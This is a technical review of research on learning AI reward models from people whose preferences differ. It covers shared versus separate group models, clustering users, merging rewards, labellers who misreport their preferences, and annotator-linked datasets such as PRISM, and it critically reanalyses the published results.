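All the published experiments have two groups, with 2 or 16 traits. A shared model with at least as many traits as groups can reproduce any set of separate models, because each group can have its own column. The shared reward models that fit the data best are therefore the same ones that separate training would find, so any difference between the methods must come from the training process. The majority supplies most of the updates to the shared layer, which probably pulls the minority's scores towards the majority's, and training for three to five passes over the data may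 stop before the two groups' scores have fully separated.

### Film reviews

For the main comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues changed the two groups' preferences so that they overlap. The majority cares only about brevity, while the minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. The policy is a GPT-2 model that continues a review from its first few words. A formula computes each group's true score for every text, and the simulated annotators always choose the text with the higher score.

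| Minority share | Minority score, separate | Minority score, shared | Majority score, separate | Majority score, shared | Minority win rate, separate | Minority win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 | 21.38% | 25.26% |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 25.21% | 26.01% |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 | 28.31% | 31.80% |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 | 23.97% | 31.49% |

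The win rates look low because the tested policy is compared with a very strong reference, a max-min policy trained on the true scores instead of learned ones. The reference policy's average score is 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the tested policy scores higher than the reference, so an equally good policy would win about half the time. The win rates in the previous section were measured against the original model instead.

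Sharing helps the minority at every proportion, and at 1% it closes a little under half of the gap to the reference. But a shortage of data can't fully explain the benefit. A 1% minority with sharing scores higher than a 20% minority with a separate model, which has 20 times as much data. The majority also gains more than the minority. When the minority is 1%, the majority's score rises from 0.445 to 0.693, although it supplied 99% of the comparisons and should already have had an excellent reward model.

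This pattern could come from a noisy minority model that misdirects the max-min training. It could also come from the difficulty of comparing scores across reward models, which a shared layer may reduce. The conference version of *SharedRep-RLHF* assumes linear rewards to make the comparison meaningful, but linearity fixes only the zero point of each group's scores and doesn't determine what a zero means to the group's members.

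The majority's win rates are less favourable to sharing. At a 5% minority share, the policy trained with separate models has a lower average score by the majority's standard, but it beats the reference on 34.25% of prompts, compared with 15.37% with sharing. Its output must vary more in quality, with more very good and very bad texts. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the higher win rate reflects a bias towards the majority, but this is hard to reconcile with the majority's lower average score.

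### Grade-school mathematics

The second experiment uses GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. Both groups give correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gives the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gives it to a Socratic style that works through the problem by asking guiding questions. Another model, trained on Socratic solutions, scores the style. The reference policy's average minority score is 0.415.

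| Minority share | Minority score, separate | Minority score, shared | Minority win rate, separate | Minority win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.92% | 29.72% |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.93% | 25.32% |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.43% | 28.90% |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.52% | 24.92% |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.65% | 22.76% |

The abstract's gain of "up to 20%" is the 20-point difference in win rate when the minority share is 5%. At that share, the policy trained with separate models gets its highest majority score (0.687) and its lowest minority score (0.137), so training meant to protect the worst-off group favored the majority.

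At 15% and 20%, separate models do better for the minority, as expected from the trade-off between bias and variance. A separate model's error comes mainly from having too little data, so it shrinks as data arrives. A shared model needs less data, but the majority's influence on the shared layer can leave an error that remains however much data arrives. Suppose this lasting squared error is 0.1, and a separate model's squared error is 100 divided by the group's number of comparisons. The separate model's squared error is then ten times the shared model's with 100 comparisons, equal to it with 1,000, and half of it with 2,000.

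The numbers fit this account only roughly. The separate models' minority score should rise steadily with the minority's share, but it is higher at 1% than at 5% or 10%. The shared model's score falls from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority supplies more data, which the trade-off doesn't explain. The reported margins of error are only 0.002 to 0.004, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs. The table is therefore weak evidence for a precise threshold of 10% or 15%.

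Mukherjee and colleagues also chose the number of traits. On film reviews, 32 traits gave the largest gain in the minority's score, but they reported results for 2 because that gave the best balance and win rates. MaxMin-RLHF has no such setting, so being able to choose it may slightly favour the shared model.

A smaller test on HH-RLHF dialogues is less encouraging. The minority wants only helpful answers, while the majority weights harmlessness at 70% and helpfulness at 30%. When the minority's share is 1%, sharing raises its score from −0.038 to 0.017, but its win rate rises only from 33% to 34%. The majority has the lower score in this test, and sharing reduces it further, from −0.119 to −0.329, which is a worse result by the max-min standard.

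### Known groups that partly agree

In the experiments, the algorithm receives each annotator's group as input. Mukherjee and colleagues note that one could first run the clustering step from MaxMin-RLHF, but that step needs a usable reward model for each group to find its members. Such a model is hardest to get for a tiny group, such as a 1% group that has only one member among 100 annotators.

The groups also partly agree because of how the tests define them. Both film-review groups like brevity, both mathematics groups want correct answers, and both dialogue groups value helpfulness. None of the tests has groups with opposite preferences, unlike the earlier example with groups A and B.

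Groups with opposite preferences can still share a representation. If group A likes formal replies and group B dislikes them, the model can learn to recognise formality from A's many comparisons and needs B's few comparisons only to learn that B dislikes it. But the theory doesn't allow negative weights, so "dislikes formality" would need a separate column.

### Learning without annotator labels

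*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) develops P3L, a method for simulated vehicles and robots that allows for opposite tastes and doesn't require records of who made each choice. P3L builds on a method for language models from *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

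Both methods represent each option as a list of numbers and subtract the rejected option from the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. The methods keep each direction and its reverse, because one person may like what another dislikes. A new user answers some comparisons, and each direction gets a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to that user's choices. The user's reward is the weighted sum. The directions and weights correspond to the columns of B and to w(u), respectively.

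The anonymous choices have little effect on the shared directions. Reversing a choice flips the sign of its difference vector, which does not change the spread of the vectors around zero. The choices affect the directions only through the average that the technique subtracts at the start. The directions therefore mostly describe how the options differ, and nearly all the information about what a user wants comes from that user's own answers.

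A comparison with random directions supports this reading. Luo and colleagues extracted directions from 550,000 comparisons and tested them on five preferences for qualities of text, such as humour and scientific rigour, which stood in for real users. Each preference had five example choices. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 71.4% for a single reward to 90.0% for the weighted directions. One set of random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from the weighting.

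Kalra and colleagues simulated users who each care about one objective, such as driving fast or opening the microwave. They compared the anonymous version with one that uses annotator identities to learn a better representation of behaviour. Accuracy is the share of a user's new choices that the reward predicts, and the policy result is the average reward or, in the kitchen tasks, the success rate.

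| Task | Users | Accuracy, single reward | Accuracy, anonymous | Accuracy, identities known | Policy, single reward | Policy, anonymous | Policy, identities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 3 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% | 4.3 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Robot arm reaching | 4 | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 16.7 | 28.6 | 31.7 |
| Humanoid robot | 5 | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% | −48.4 | −38.8 | −10.5 |
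| Kitchen, two tasks | 2 | 50.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| Kitchen, three tasks | 3 | 53.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% | 18% | 24% | 80% |
| Kitchen, four tasks | 4 | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% | 0% | 5% | 66% |

The anonymous version predicts choices better than a single reward in every task, but accurate predictions don't always lead to the behaviour the user wants. In the two-task kitchen it predicts 90.4% of choices, yet the robot does what the user wants only a third of the time. When identities are known, the robot succeeds 83% of the time. Anonymous feedback succeeds most clearly with the robot arm, where accuracy was 94.3% after 30 answers even for a user whose objective was missing from the training data.

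Other tasks required more answers from the user, up to 250 for the humanoid. Developers also have to set the number of directions in advance, which Kalra and colleagues did by trying several values. Neither team fitted one set of weights to the pooled answers of a small group, which would be the closest equivalent to SharedRep-RLHF.

Strong assumptions can sometimes replace annotator labels. In a toy example, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers two annotators' separate preferences from unlabelled choices, but only after specifying the correct model of how the annotators behave.

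A cheaper safeguard is to ask some annotators the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that lasting disagreement is twice the difference between how often two different annotators disagree and how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the example of groups A and B, two random annotators disagree 38% of the time, while one annotator asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time. If everyone picked reply 1 with probability 0.74, both figures would be 38%. The test requires knowing which two answers came from the same annotator, but not the annotator's name or group.

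## Clustering users: how many groups to learn

MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF start from a fixed number of groups. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses what changes as that number grows. It describes three ways to use the same feedback: a reward for each person, a reward for each cluster of similar people, and a single reward that merges everyone's.

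The individual, clustered and merged versions all build rewards from shared features, much like the trait scores in SharedRep-RLHF. The individual version gives each person their own weights, while the clustered version uses the same weights for everyone in a cluster. The merged version estimates each person's reward and then combines the estimates.

### Each user counts toward one cluster

Suppose there are U users with n comparisons each, and the developer wants G clusters. The algorithm looks for the G rewards that maximise

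total = Σ over users u of [ max over clusters g of Σ log P_g(each choice by u) ]

where P_g is the Bradley-Terry probability under cluster g's reward. The inner sum measures how well a cluster's reward explains one user's choices, and the maximum keeps only the best-fitting cluster. Take a user who picked reply 1 in 8 of 10 comparisons. A cluster that gives reply 1 a probability of 0.9 scores about −5.4 for this user, and one that gives it 0.1 scores about −18.6. Only the −5.4 enters the total. The expectation-maximization procedure in MaxMin-RLHF climbs the same total.

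A developer can't use this objective to choose the number of clusters, G. Adding a cluster never lowers the best total, because the new cluster could copy an existing one, and the total is highest when every user has their own cluster. Instead, the developer has to compare values of G on choices held out from training.

Park and colleagues also describe ClusterDPO, which uses no reward models. It picks G users at random and uses DPO to train a separate policy on each user's choices. In every later round, it picks another G users, assigns each to the policy that best explains their choices, and trains the policies a little further on those users' data. The random start is risky for a minority. With two clusters and a minority that makes up 10% of users, both starting users come from the majority about 81% of the time.

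### More clusters, less data for each

The main theorem on clustering bounds how much reward the average user loses because their cluster's policy isn't the best one for them. Leaving out one minor term, it has this form:

average loss ≤ C · [ m·G·log(n/m)/n + log(2G/δ)/n + S/(U·n) + D² ]^(1/4)

The first term is the error from estimating the clusters' rewards. Each of the G clusters has m weights, so more clusters mean more weights to learn from the same data. The term with log(2G/δ) is the error from assigning users to clusters, and it grows only slowly with G (δ is the chance that the bound fails). S measures how complicated the shared features may be, and all users' comparisons help to learn those features. D is the average mismatch between users and their clusters. It falls as G rises, and reaches zero when each user has their own cluster.

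A user's mismatch with their cluster is the largest difference, over all the reward models under consideration, between how well a model explains that user's choices and how well it explains the whole cluster's. If groups A and B from the earlier example share a single cluster, the mismatch is 0.16 times the largest allowed reward gap for a member of A and 0.64 times that gap for a member of B, the same two numbers as in the MaxMin-RLHF bound. Separating the groups correctly into two clusters reduces both values to zero. The measure is also affected by differences in what people compared, so a programmer and a cook with identical tastes could look mismatched because they judged different prompts.

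Taken literally, the bound can't show that clustering helps. It divides the estimation term by n, the number of comparisons from one user, although a cluster of 50 people has 50 times as many to learn from. The paper's bound for individual rewards has a square root where this one has a fourth root, so with enough comparisons per user it is better for any number of clusters. Halving the estimation term takes roughly 16 times as much data per user with clustering, compared with 4 times for individual rewards. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of users to clusters.

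The trade-off remains when the pooled data is counted, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 users differ only in how long they like answers to be, with tastes spread evenly from −1 (very short) to 1 (very long). Splitting that range into G equal clusters and treating everyone in a cluster as having its average taste gives a mean squared mismatch of 1/(3G²). Suppose also that a reward model's squared estimation error is 20 divided by the number of comparisons it learned from. With 10 comparisons per user, each cluster has 1,000/G comparisons, so this error is 0.02 × G.

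| Clusters | Mismatch | Estimation error, 10 comparisons per user | Total, 10 per user | Total, 100 per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.02 | 0.353 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.04 | 0.123 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.06 | 0.097 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0.113 | 0.023 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 0.147 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.000 | 0.200 |

Three clusters work best with 10 comparisons per user, and seven work best with 100. Learning a separate reward for each user does far worse than learning a single shared reward when data is scarce, and somewhat better when it isn't. An intermediate number of clusters beats both in either case.

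These users don't fall into natural groups at all, since their tastes form an even spread. Clustering helps anyway, and the best number depends on how much data there is. Finding that three clusters predict best is therefore no evidence that there are three kinds of people. (The example also assumes that every user lands in the right cluster, which 10 comparisons wouldn't guarantee.)

### Who sets the number

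Sometimes practical constraints, rather than the data, limit the number of clusters. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* leaves the number of clusters to whoever deploys the robots, because each policy needs its own safety checks. In the United States, medical exoskeletons require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every wearer. In the paper's simulations with sparse and noisy feedback, one policy per cluster served users better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user, as the trade-off predicts.

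To help clusters that become too small during training, the method also gives users outside a cluster a small weight in that cluster's reward model, which the paper calls a leak. With 30 users and a leak of 0.05, a cluster of 20 gets 2% of its training weight from outsiders, while a cluster of 2 gets 41%. This stabilises the small cluster, but if its users really do have different preferences, it also pulls their reward model toward everyone else's.

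*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* fixes the number of groups before training the reward models, so that mistakes in discovering groups don't affect its comparison of separate and pooled training. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) treats the number as unknown and links two users according to a threshold. This still requires a decision, because the threshold determines how finely the method divides users.

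Choosing how many groups to learn involves more than prediction. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group of people choosing a restaurant, who may be happier if they split up but might also split up when they don't need to. They add that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everybody, and that several AI systems with different goals could come into conflict.

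### Two tests on Reddit summaries

Park and colleagues tested reward models on a public dataset in which workers with known IDs compared summaries of Reddit posts. For each of the five workers with the most comparisons, they sampled 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for validation. The models were GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion). The clustered version used two clusters.

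With Llama 3, individual and clustered rewards predicted the workers' choices better than a pooled reward (p < 0.006). The paper plots the accuracies without listing them, so the size of the gain is less clear than its statistical reliability. Individual rewards did better when the team trained the upper 30% of the network's layers than when it froze the whole network and trained only a final layer.

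This is good evidence that the five workers differed in stable ways. It is weak evidence about how many clusters to learn, because the team tried only two, and five people leave few options between one shared reward and one for each person. Clusters should also help most when each person supplies little data, but these workers were the most prolific in the dataset, and each supplied thousands of comparisons.

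A smaller study from January 2026, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used more workers from the same dataset. It clustered 21 of the 40 workers who appeared in both its training and test splits. It trained GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, to predict choices while learning an embedding for each worker, a list of 16 numbers meant to capture their taste. It then divided the workers into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings and trained a reward model for each group.

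| Reward model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Pooled, all 21 workers | 52.1% |
| Group 1 | 53.2% |
| Group 2 | 52.7% |

The gains are 1.1 and 0.6 percentage points. All three models are barely better than chance, so the main problem is probably that none of them learned much about what makes a good summary.

The groups may also be close to random. The highest listed similarity between two of these workers is 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random lists of 16 numbers, about seven pairs would exceed that by chance. With embeddings of length 8, the study highlights entirely different pairs of workers as similar. A control that randomly assigned workers to two groups would have shown whether the clustering helped.

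The study tests only one number of groups, although it describes its algorithm as finding the optimal number. It doesn't include individual reward models or train policies, and it lists testing the generated text as future work.

### When differences between users help

Pooling works through the shared features, so its benefit depends on whether one person's choices can improve the features for someone else. If every user gives brevity and cheerfulness equal weight, their choices depend only on the sum of the two scores. A model that mistakes some brevity for cheerfulness predicts those choices just as well as a correct model, but it predicts less well for a new user who cares mostly about brevity.

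*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this into a formal condition. In each round, a system offers a user some responses, sees which one the user picks and updates its model. Its regret is the reward users lose when the response it ranks highest isn't their true favourite. If users' weights vary in every direction that could change which response is best, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If they don't, Kang argues, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for a broad class of learning methods.

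In a simulation with 10 users and 10 traits, the system made nearly all its mistakes early. In one of three runs, total regret reached 37,805 and stopped rising after round 102,781 of 400,000. In the other two, the system made a few mistakes later. All three runs used the same set of users, who met the diversity condition, so the simulation didn't cover cases where that condition fails.

The claim that diversity is necessary looks doubtful. Two models that predict every current user's choices equally well must rank the responses in the same order for each user, so they recommend the same responses even if they represent brevity differently. Kang also assumes that each user's favourite beats the next-best response by a fixed margin, which rules out near-ties. Under these assumptions it's hard to see how the slow case could arise, and Kang's theorem for recorded data reaches its fast rate without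 the diversity condition.

Diversity matters more clearly for new users. Park and colleagues learn a new user's weights while keeping the shared features fixed. This works only if earlier users revealed every trait the new user cares about, so they assume that users are diverse. Without that assumption, their bound for the average existing user still improves as more people join, but they can't prove the same improvement for each user individually.

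### Merging the rewards again

A developer who has to give everyone the same model can still learn separate rewards and merge them afterwards. Park and colleagues use a family of rules with one adjustable number, α:

merged reward = (1/α) · log[ average over users of exp(α · reward) ]

At α = 0, the rule becomes the plain average of the users' rewards. The merged reward approaches the lowest of those rewards as α falls toward minus infinity, and the highest as α rises toward infinity. Suppose one user gives reply 1 a reward of 4, another gives it 0, and both give reply 2 a reward of 1.8.

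| α | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0 | 1.8 | Reply 2 |
| −1 | 0.68 | 1.8 | Reply 2 |
| 0 (average) | 2 | 1.8 | Reply 1 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.8 | Reply 1 |
| Infinity (maximum) | 4 | 1.8 | Reply 1 |

The same formula can merge clusters' rewards, but then the developer has to decide whether a cluster of 1,000 people should count more than a cluster of 10. This decision doesn't matter if the developer takes the minimum or maximum reward across clusters, since both ignore cluster size.

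The minimum rule here is stricter than the max-min objective of MaxMin-RLHF. The minimum rule takes the lowest group reward for each response, while MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' average rewards across all the policy's responses. Suppose one response gives two groups rewards of 1 and −1, and another gives them −1 and 1. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the policy can alternate between the two and bring both groups' averages to 0. Under the minimum rule, both responses score −1, so alternating doesn't improve the score.

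Park and colleagues present the family as the only one that meets six requirements from social choice theory. One of these is the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one. Positive values of α violate this principle. At α = 1, rewards of 4 and 0 merge to 3.33, while an even split of 2 and 2 merges to 2.

Arbitrary constants are a problem for the minimum rule too. Adding 3 to all of the second user's scores raises reply 1's minimum score from 0 to 3, so reply 1 now wins under that rule. Under the plain average, reply 1 wins by 0.2 both before and after the change.

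The paper tested merging using ratings of the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries in place of different people's rewards. It shows summaries of five Reddit posts under five values of α but doesn't measure which rule worked best.

### Lying to move the result

Merging rewards gives people a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues show this with labellers who state a probability for each answer. The minimum rule assigns each answer the lowest probability that any labeller gave it, then rescales the results to add up to one.

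Suppose one labeller thinks the first of two answers should have a probability of 0.6, and all the others think it should have 0.2. The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, so the merged probability of the first is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 1/3. If the first labeller reports 13/15 instead of 0.6, the lowest probability for the second answer drops to 2/15, and the merged probability of the first becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 2/15), or 0.6, as that labeller wanted.

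This works against any number of honest labellers, so a rule that protects a lone dissenter also gives a great deal of power to one who lies. Under a plain average, reporting 1 instead of the honest value raises the result only from 0.28 to 0.36 with five labellers, and from 0.204 to 0.208 with 100.

The proposed remedy is to charge labellers, using a standard method adapted from auction theory. Each labeller pays for the harm their report does to the others, measured as the others' total distance from the merged result minus the smallest total they could have had without that labeller. The table shows the charges for the five labellers above, using a plain average and squared distances.

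| Dissenter's report | Merged result | Squared distance from true view | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.28 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.128 |
| 1 (exaggerated) | 0.36 | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.160 |

A dissenter who lies can bring the result closer to their own view, but their charge rises by more than they gain, so reporting honestly is the best strategy whatever the others report.

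But honest dissenters pay more for being unusual. In this example, the dissenter pays 16 times as much as each of the other four, which is odd for a method meant to take minorities seriously. The calculation also requires a monetary value for having a model one disagrees with. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge like a tax, or that a company could deduct it from labellers' pay. Neither seems likely for ordinary users, who give feedback for free and could stop.

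Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say such payments are often impractical and look for a method without them. They prove that labellers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF. They also prove that with k labellers, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. This follows from a classic theorem about voting, under which such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

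As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeller's reward weights and take the median of each weight. Conitzer and colleagues use a simple example to show why exaggeration affects a median less than an average. Three people would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6. If the first reports 0, the average drops from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. Labellers still have a small incentive to lie under Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, but it shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons. The method's guarantee assumes that a policy can adjust each trait independently, which is doubtful for pairs such as brevity and completeness.

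If 80% of labellers like formal replies and 20% dislike them, the median reflects the 80%'s preference, as a majority vote would, and the minority gets replies it dislikes. Training a separate policy for each cluster avoids this. It also weakens the motive to exaggerate, because a person's feedback then mostly affects people with similar tastes. Someone could still pose as a member of another cluster to spoil its policy, but that wouldn't improve the answers they get themselves.

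## Real annotators: group models against one model and individual models

Most of the experiments so far used simulated annotators, whose groups the researchers defined. With real people, a group model is useful only if membership predicts choices that a pooled model gets wrong. A person's own past choices may also predict their preferences better than any group does. Comparing group, pooled and individual models requires data that record who made each choice.

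### Datasets that identify the annotator

HH-RLHF, the widely used set of comparisons mentioned earlier, doesn't link choices to people. PRISM and Community Alignment do.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Choices linked to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
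| Prompts judged by at least 10 people | None | None | 2,582 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

The participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) were born in 75 countries. Each person first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about their own values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The full group of participants still skews white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

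The Community Alignment dataset, from a team at Meta, covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose the best of four responses and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that how developers produce the responses matters as much as who judges them. For example, if someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would like a reply that appeals to their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four responses are secular, an annotator's choice doesn't show which kind they prefer.

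Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses independently from one model, as developers usually do. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a response expressing traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority. When they asked a model to write four responses with diverse values together, the figure rose to 60%.

They then checked whether the candidates affect what a model can learn. They had GPT-4o play an annotator who always preferred one kind of value, then trained Llama models on its choices. With independently sampled candidates, including PRISM's original responses from 21 models, the fine-tuned models' win rates against the untrained model stayed close to 50%. Win rates reached about 70% to 90% with the deliberately varied candidates. A study that finds little difference between groups may therefore have shown people responses too similar to reveal their disagreements.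 Community Alignment has the opposite bias, since its candidates were made to contrast and probably cause more disagreement than everyday responses would.

### What a country or an age predicts

Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether identity predicted the topic, controlling for the type of conversation. About 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people brought up gender more often than men, and older people asked more about elections and travel.

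These differences don't call for a group model, because a pooled reward model receives the prompt as input and can learn separately what makes a good answer about travel or about gender. Groups matter when people want different answers to the same question. PRISM has some cases of this kind. In one cluster of near-identical messages, users ask whether God exists, and they include seven religious and seven irreligious people. Kirk and colleagues found that individuals' ratings still differed when the question was the same, but the clusters are too small to support many conclusions about groups.

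Rankings of the 21 models also vary by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 is 4 places lower among participants in the United States, one of the Llama models is 7 places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model is 7 places higher in Africa. But when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the ranking changed a good deal from one sample to the next. So in a region with about that many participants, some models would move several places by chance.

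In the American sample of the same data, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time. Kirk and colleagues also let small panels choose one model for everybody. Compared with the models chosen by representative panels of 100 people, those chosen by panels of 100 white Americans did better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white.

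A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues tested declared groups more directly. They showed 3,000 people from each of the same five countries everyday prompts with several responses. Most sets of responses contrasted either traditional with secular values, or "survival" values (economic and physical security) with "self-expression" values (autonomy and tolerance). These two dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about matters such as God and abortion. For the everyday prompts, they didn't explain differences between countries, though people within each country varied widely.

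The finding about countries is the stronger of the two, because with 3,000 people per country, a sizeable difference in averages would have been hard to miss. Each person's score is based on far less data. Participants saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a typical person made about seven choices on each if the split was even. The main analysis also dropped choices of a default response. Someone picking at random among a traditional, a balanced and a secular response would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many such people would also cluster around "balanced", with some in every corner of the chart. The spread of scores therefore doesn't prove that people within a country have stable differences in taste.

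### What a group label adds once the person is known

A person's country and age are fixed, so they would add nothing to a model that already captured that person's tastes exactly. Demographic attributes can therefore improve on an individual model only while that model has too little data.

An invented example shows how quickly the advantage shrinks. Suppose taste is a single number, normally distributed across the population with a variance of 1, and each answer measures it with a normally distributed error of variance 5. The table gives the expected squared error of the best estimate, depending on how much of the variation in taste the group label explains. The last two rows use the median number of comparisons per person in PRISM and Community Alignment.

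| Answers from the person | No label | Label explains 10% | Label explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 67 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.065 |

A label that explains a tenth of the variation is about as informative as half an answer from the user, and one that explains half the variation is as informative as five answers. Real tastes have many dimensions, so a label would stay useful for longer than this. The user also has to answer only one question to provide it. But a country label would explain almost none of the variation in the two value dimensions in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

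PRISM and Community Alignment can be used to test this with real choices, because both record annotator identities and attributes. One could train a model on attributes, another on identities and a third on both, and compare them as the number of answers per person grows. A fair test would also hold out all the answers from some people, because attributes should matter most for users who haven't answered anything yet.

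### Pooled, group and individual models on the same choices

Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, compared group models, a single shared model and individual models on human data. They used the same Reddit summaries as Park and colleagues and trained GPT-J on 23,292 comparisons from the ten most active workers.

Their method adds one trainable token in front of the text. In the individual version, each worker's token is the sum of a common part and a personal offset. In the group version, each worker's token is a weighted mix of five basic vectors. This is closer to the shared traits of SharedRep-RLHF than to five separate reward models. Training combines a loss that uses the worker's own token with a loss that uses a generic one. Workers who weren't in the training data get the generic token.

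The table gives the share of choices predicted correctly when the two losses have equal weight. For DPO, the prediction comes from the reward implied by the trained policy.

| Model | Reward model, known workers | Reward model, new workers | DPO, known workers | DPO, new workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.27% | 59.20% | 60.48% | 60.99% |
| Five groups | 59.66% | 59.90% | 60.98% | 61.27% |
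| Individual | 61.72% | 60.65% | 61.33% | 61.97% |

The individual version is best in every column, but by small margins. The test had 4,921 comparisons from known workers, so each figure for known workers has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points. The group version is slightly worse than the pooled reward model for known workers and slightly better in the other three columns. Li and colleagues didn't tune the number of groups and suggest that tuning it might help.

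The results for new workers cast doubt on whether the individual model gained by learning personal tastes. It improved on the pooled reward model by 1.45 points both for workers seen in training and for new ones. With DPO, the gain was slightly larger for the new workers. The personal offsets may absorb individual quirks and leave a cleaner common part, or the extra token may help regardless of what it represents. A control with one token shared by all workers would distinguish between these explanations.

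Without the generic loss, the individual reward model scored 58.59% and the group model 58.79%, both worse than the pooled model. Individual tokens seem to overfit when training doesn't link them to the preferences people share.

Park and colleagues found clearer gains on these summaries, perhaps partly because they had larger training sets. Li and colleagues had only about 2,300 comparisons per worker, less than half as many. Both studies used learned groups because this dataset identifies workers only by number, so neither shows how a model for a country or an age group would have performed.

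### Where personal models gain, and what they can lose

Reddit summaries may leave little to personalise. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) compares eight methods on these summaries and on two artificial datasets. Dong, Hu and colleagues first measured how much the users disagreed. The last column shows how often each user's choice matches the majority's.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Match with majority |
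|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 5 workers | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated personas | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

On the Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, with or without personalisation. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right for each worker 81–87% of the time. Li and colleagues' models reached about 60%, although on a selected part of the data, so predicting what most people like seems to be the bigger problem. The 81–87% is somewhat inflated because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people judged a pair by tossing coins, each would still match the majority 69% of the time.

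Personalisation helped much more on the artificial datasets, where the difference between methods reached 36%. Li and colleagues' method did best overall, beating separate individual reward models by up to 6%. But one of the eight users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, and the separate model worked better for that user. A pooled model performed poorly for this user and Li and colleagues' method only partly corrected this, so sharing across users disadvantages someone with unusual preferences.

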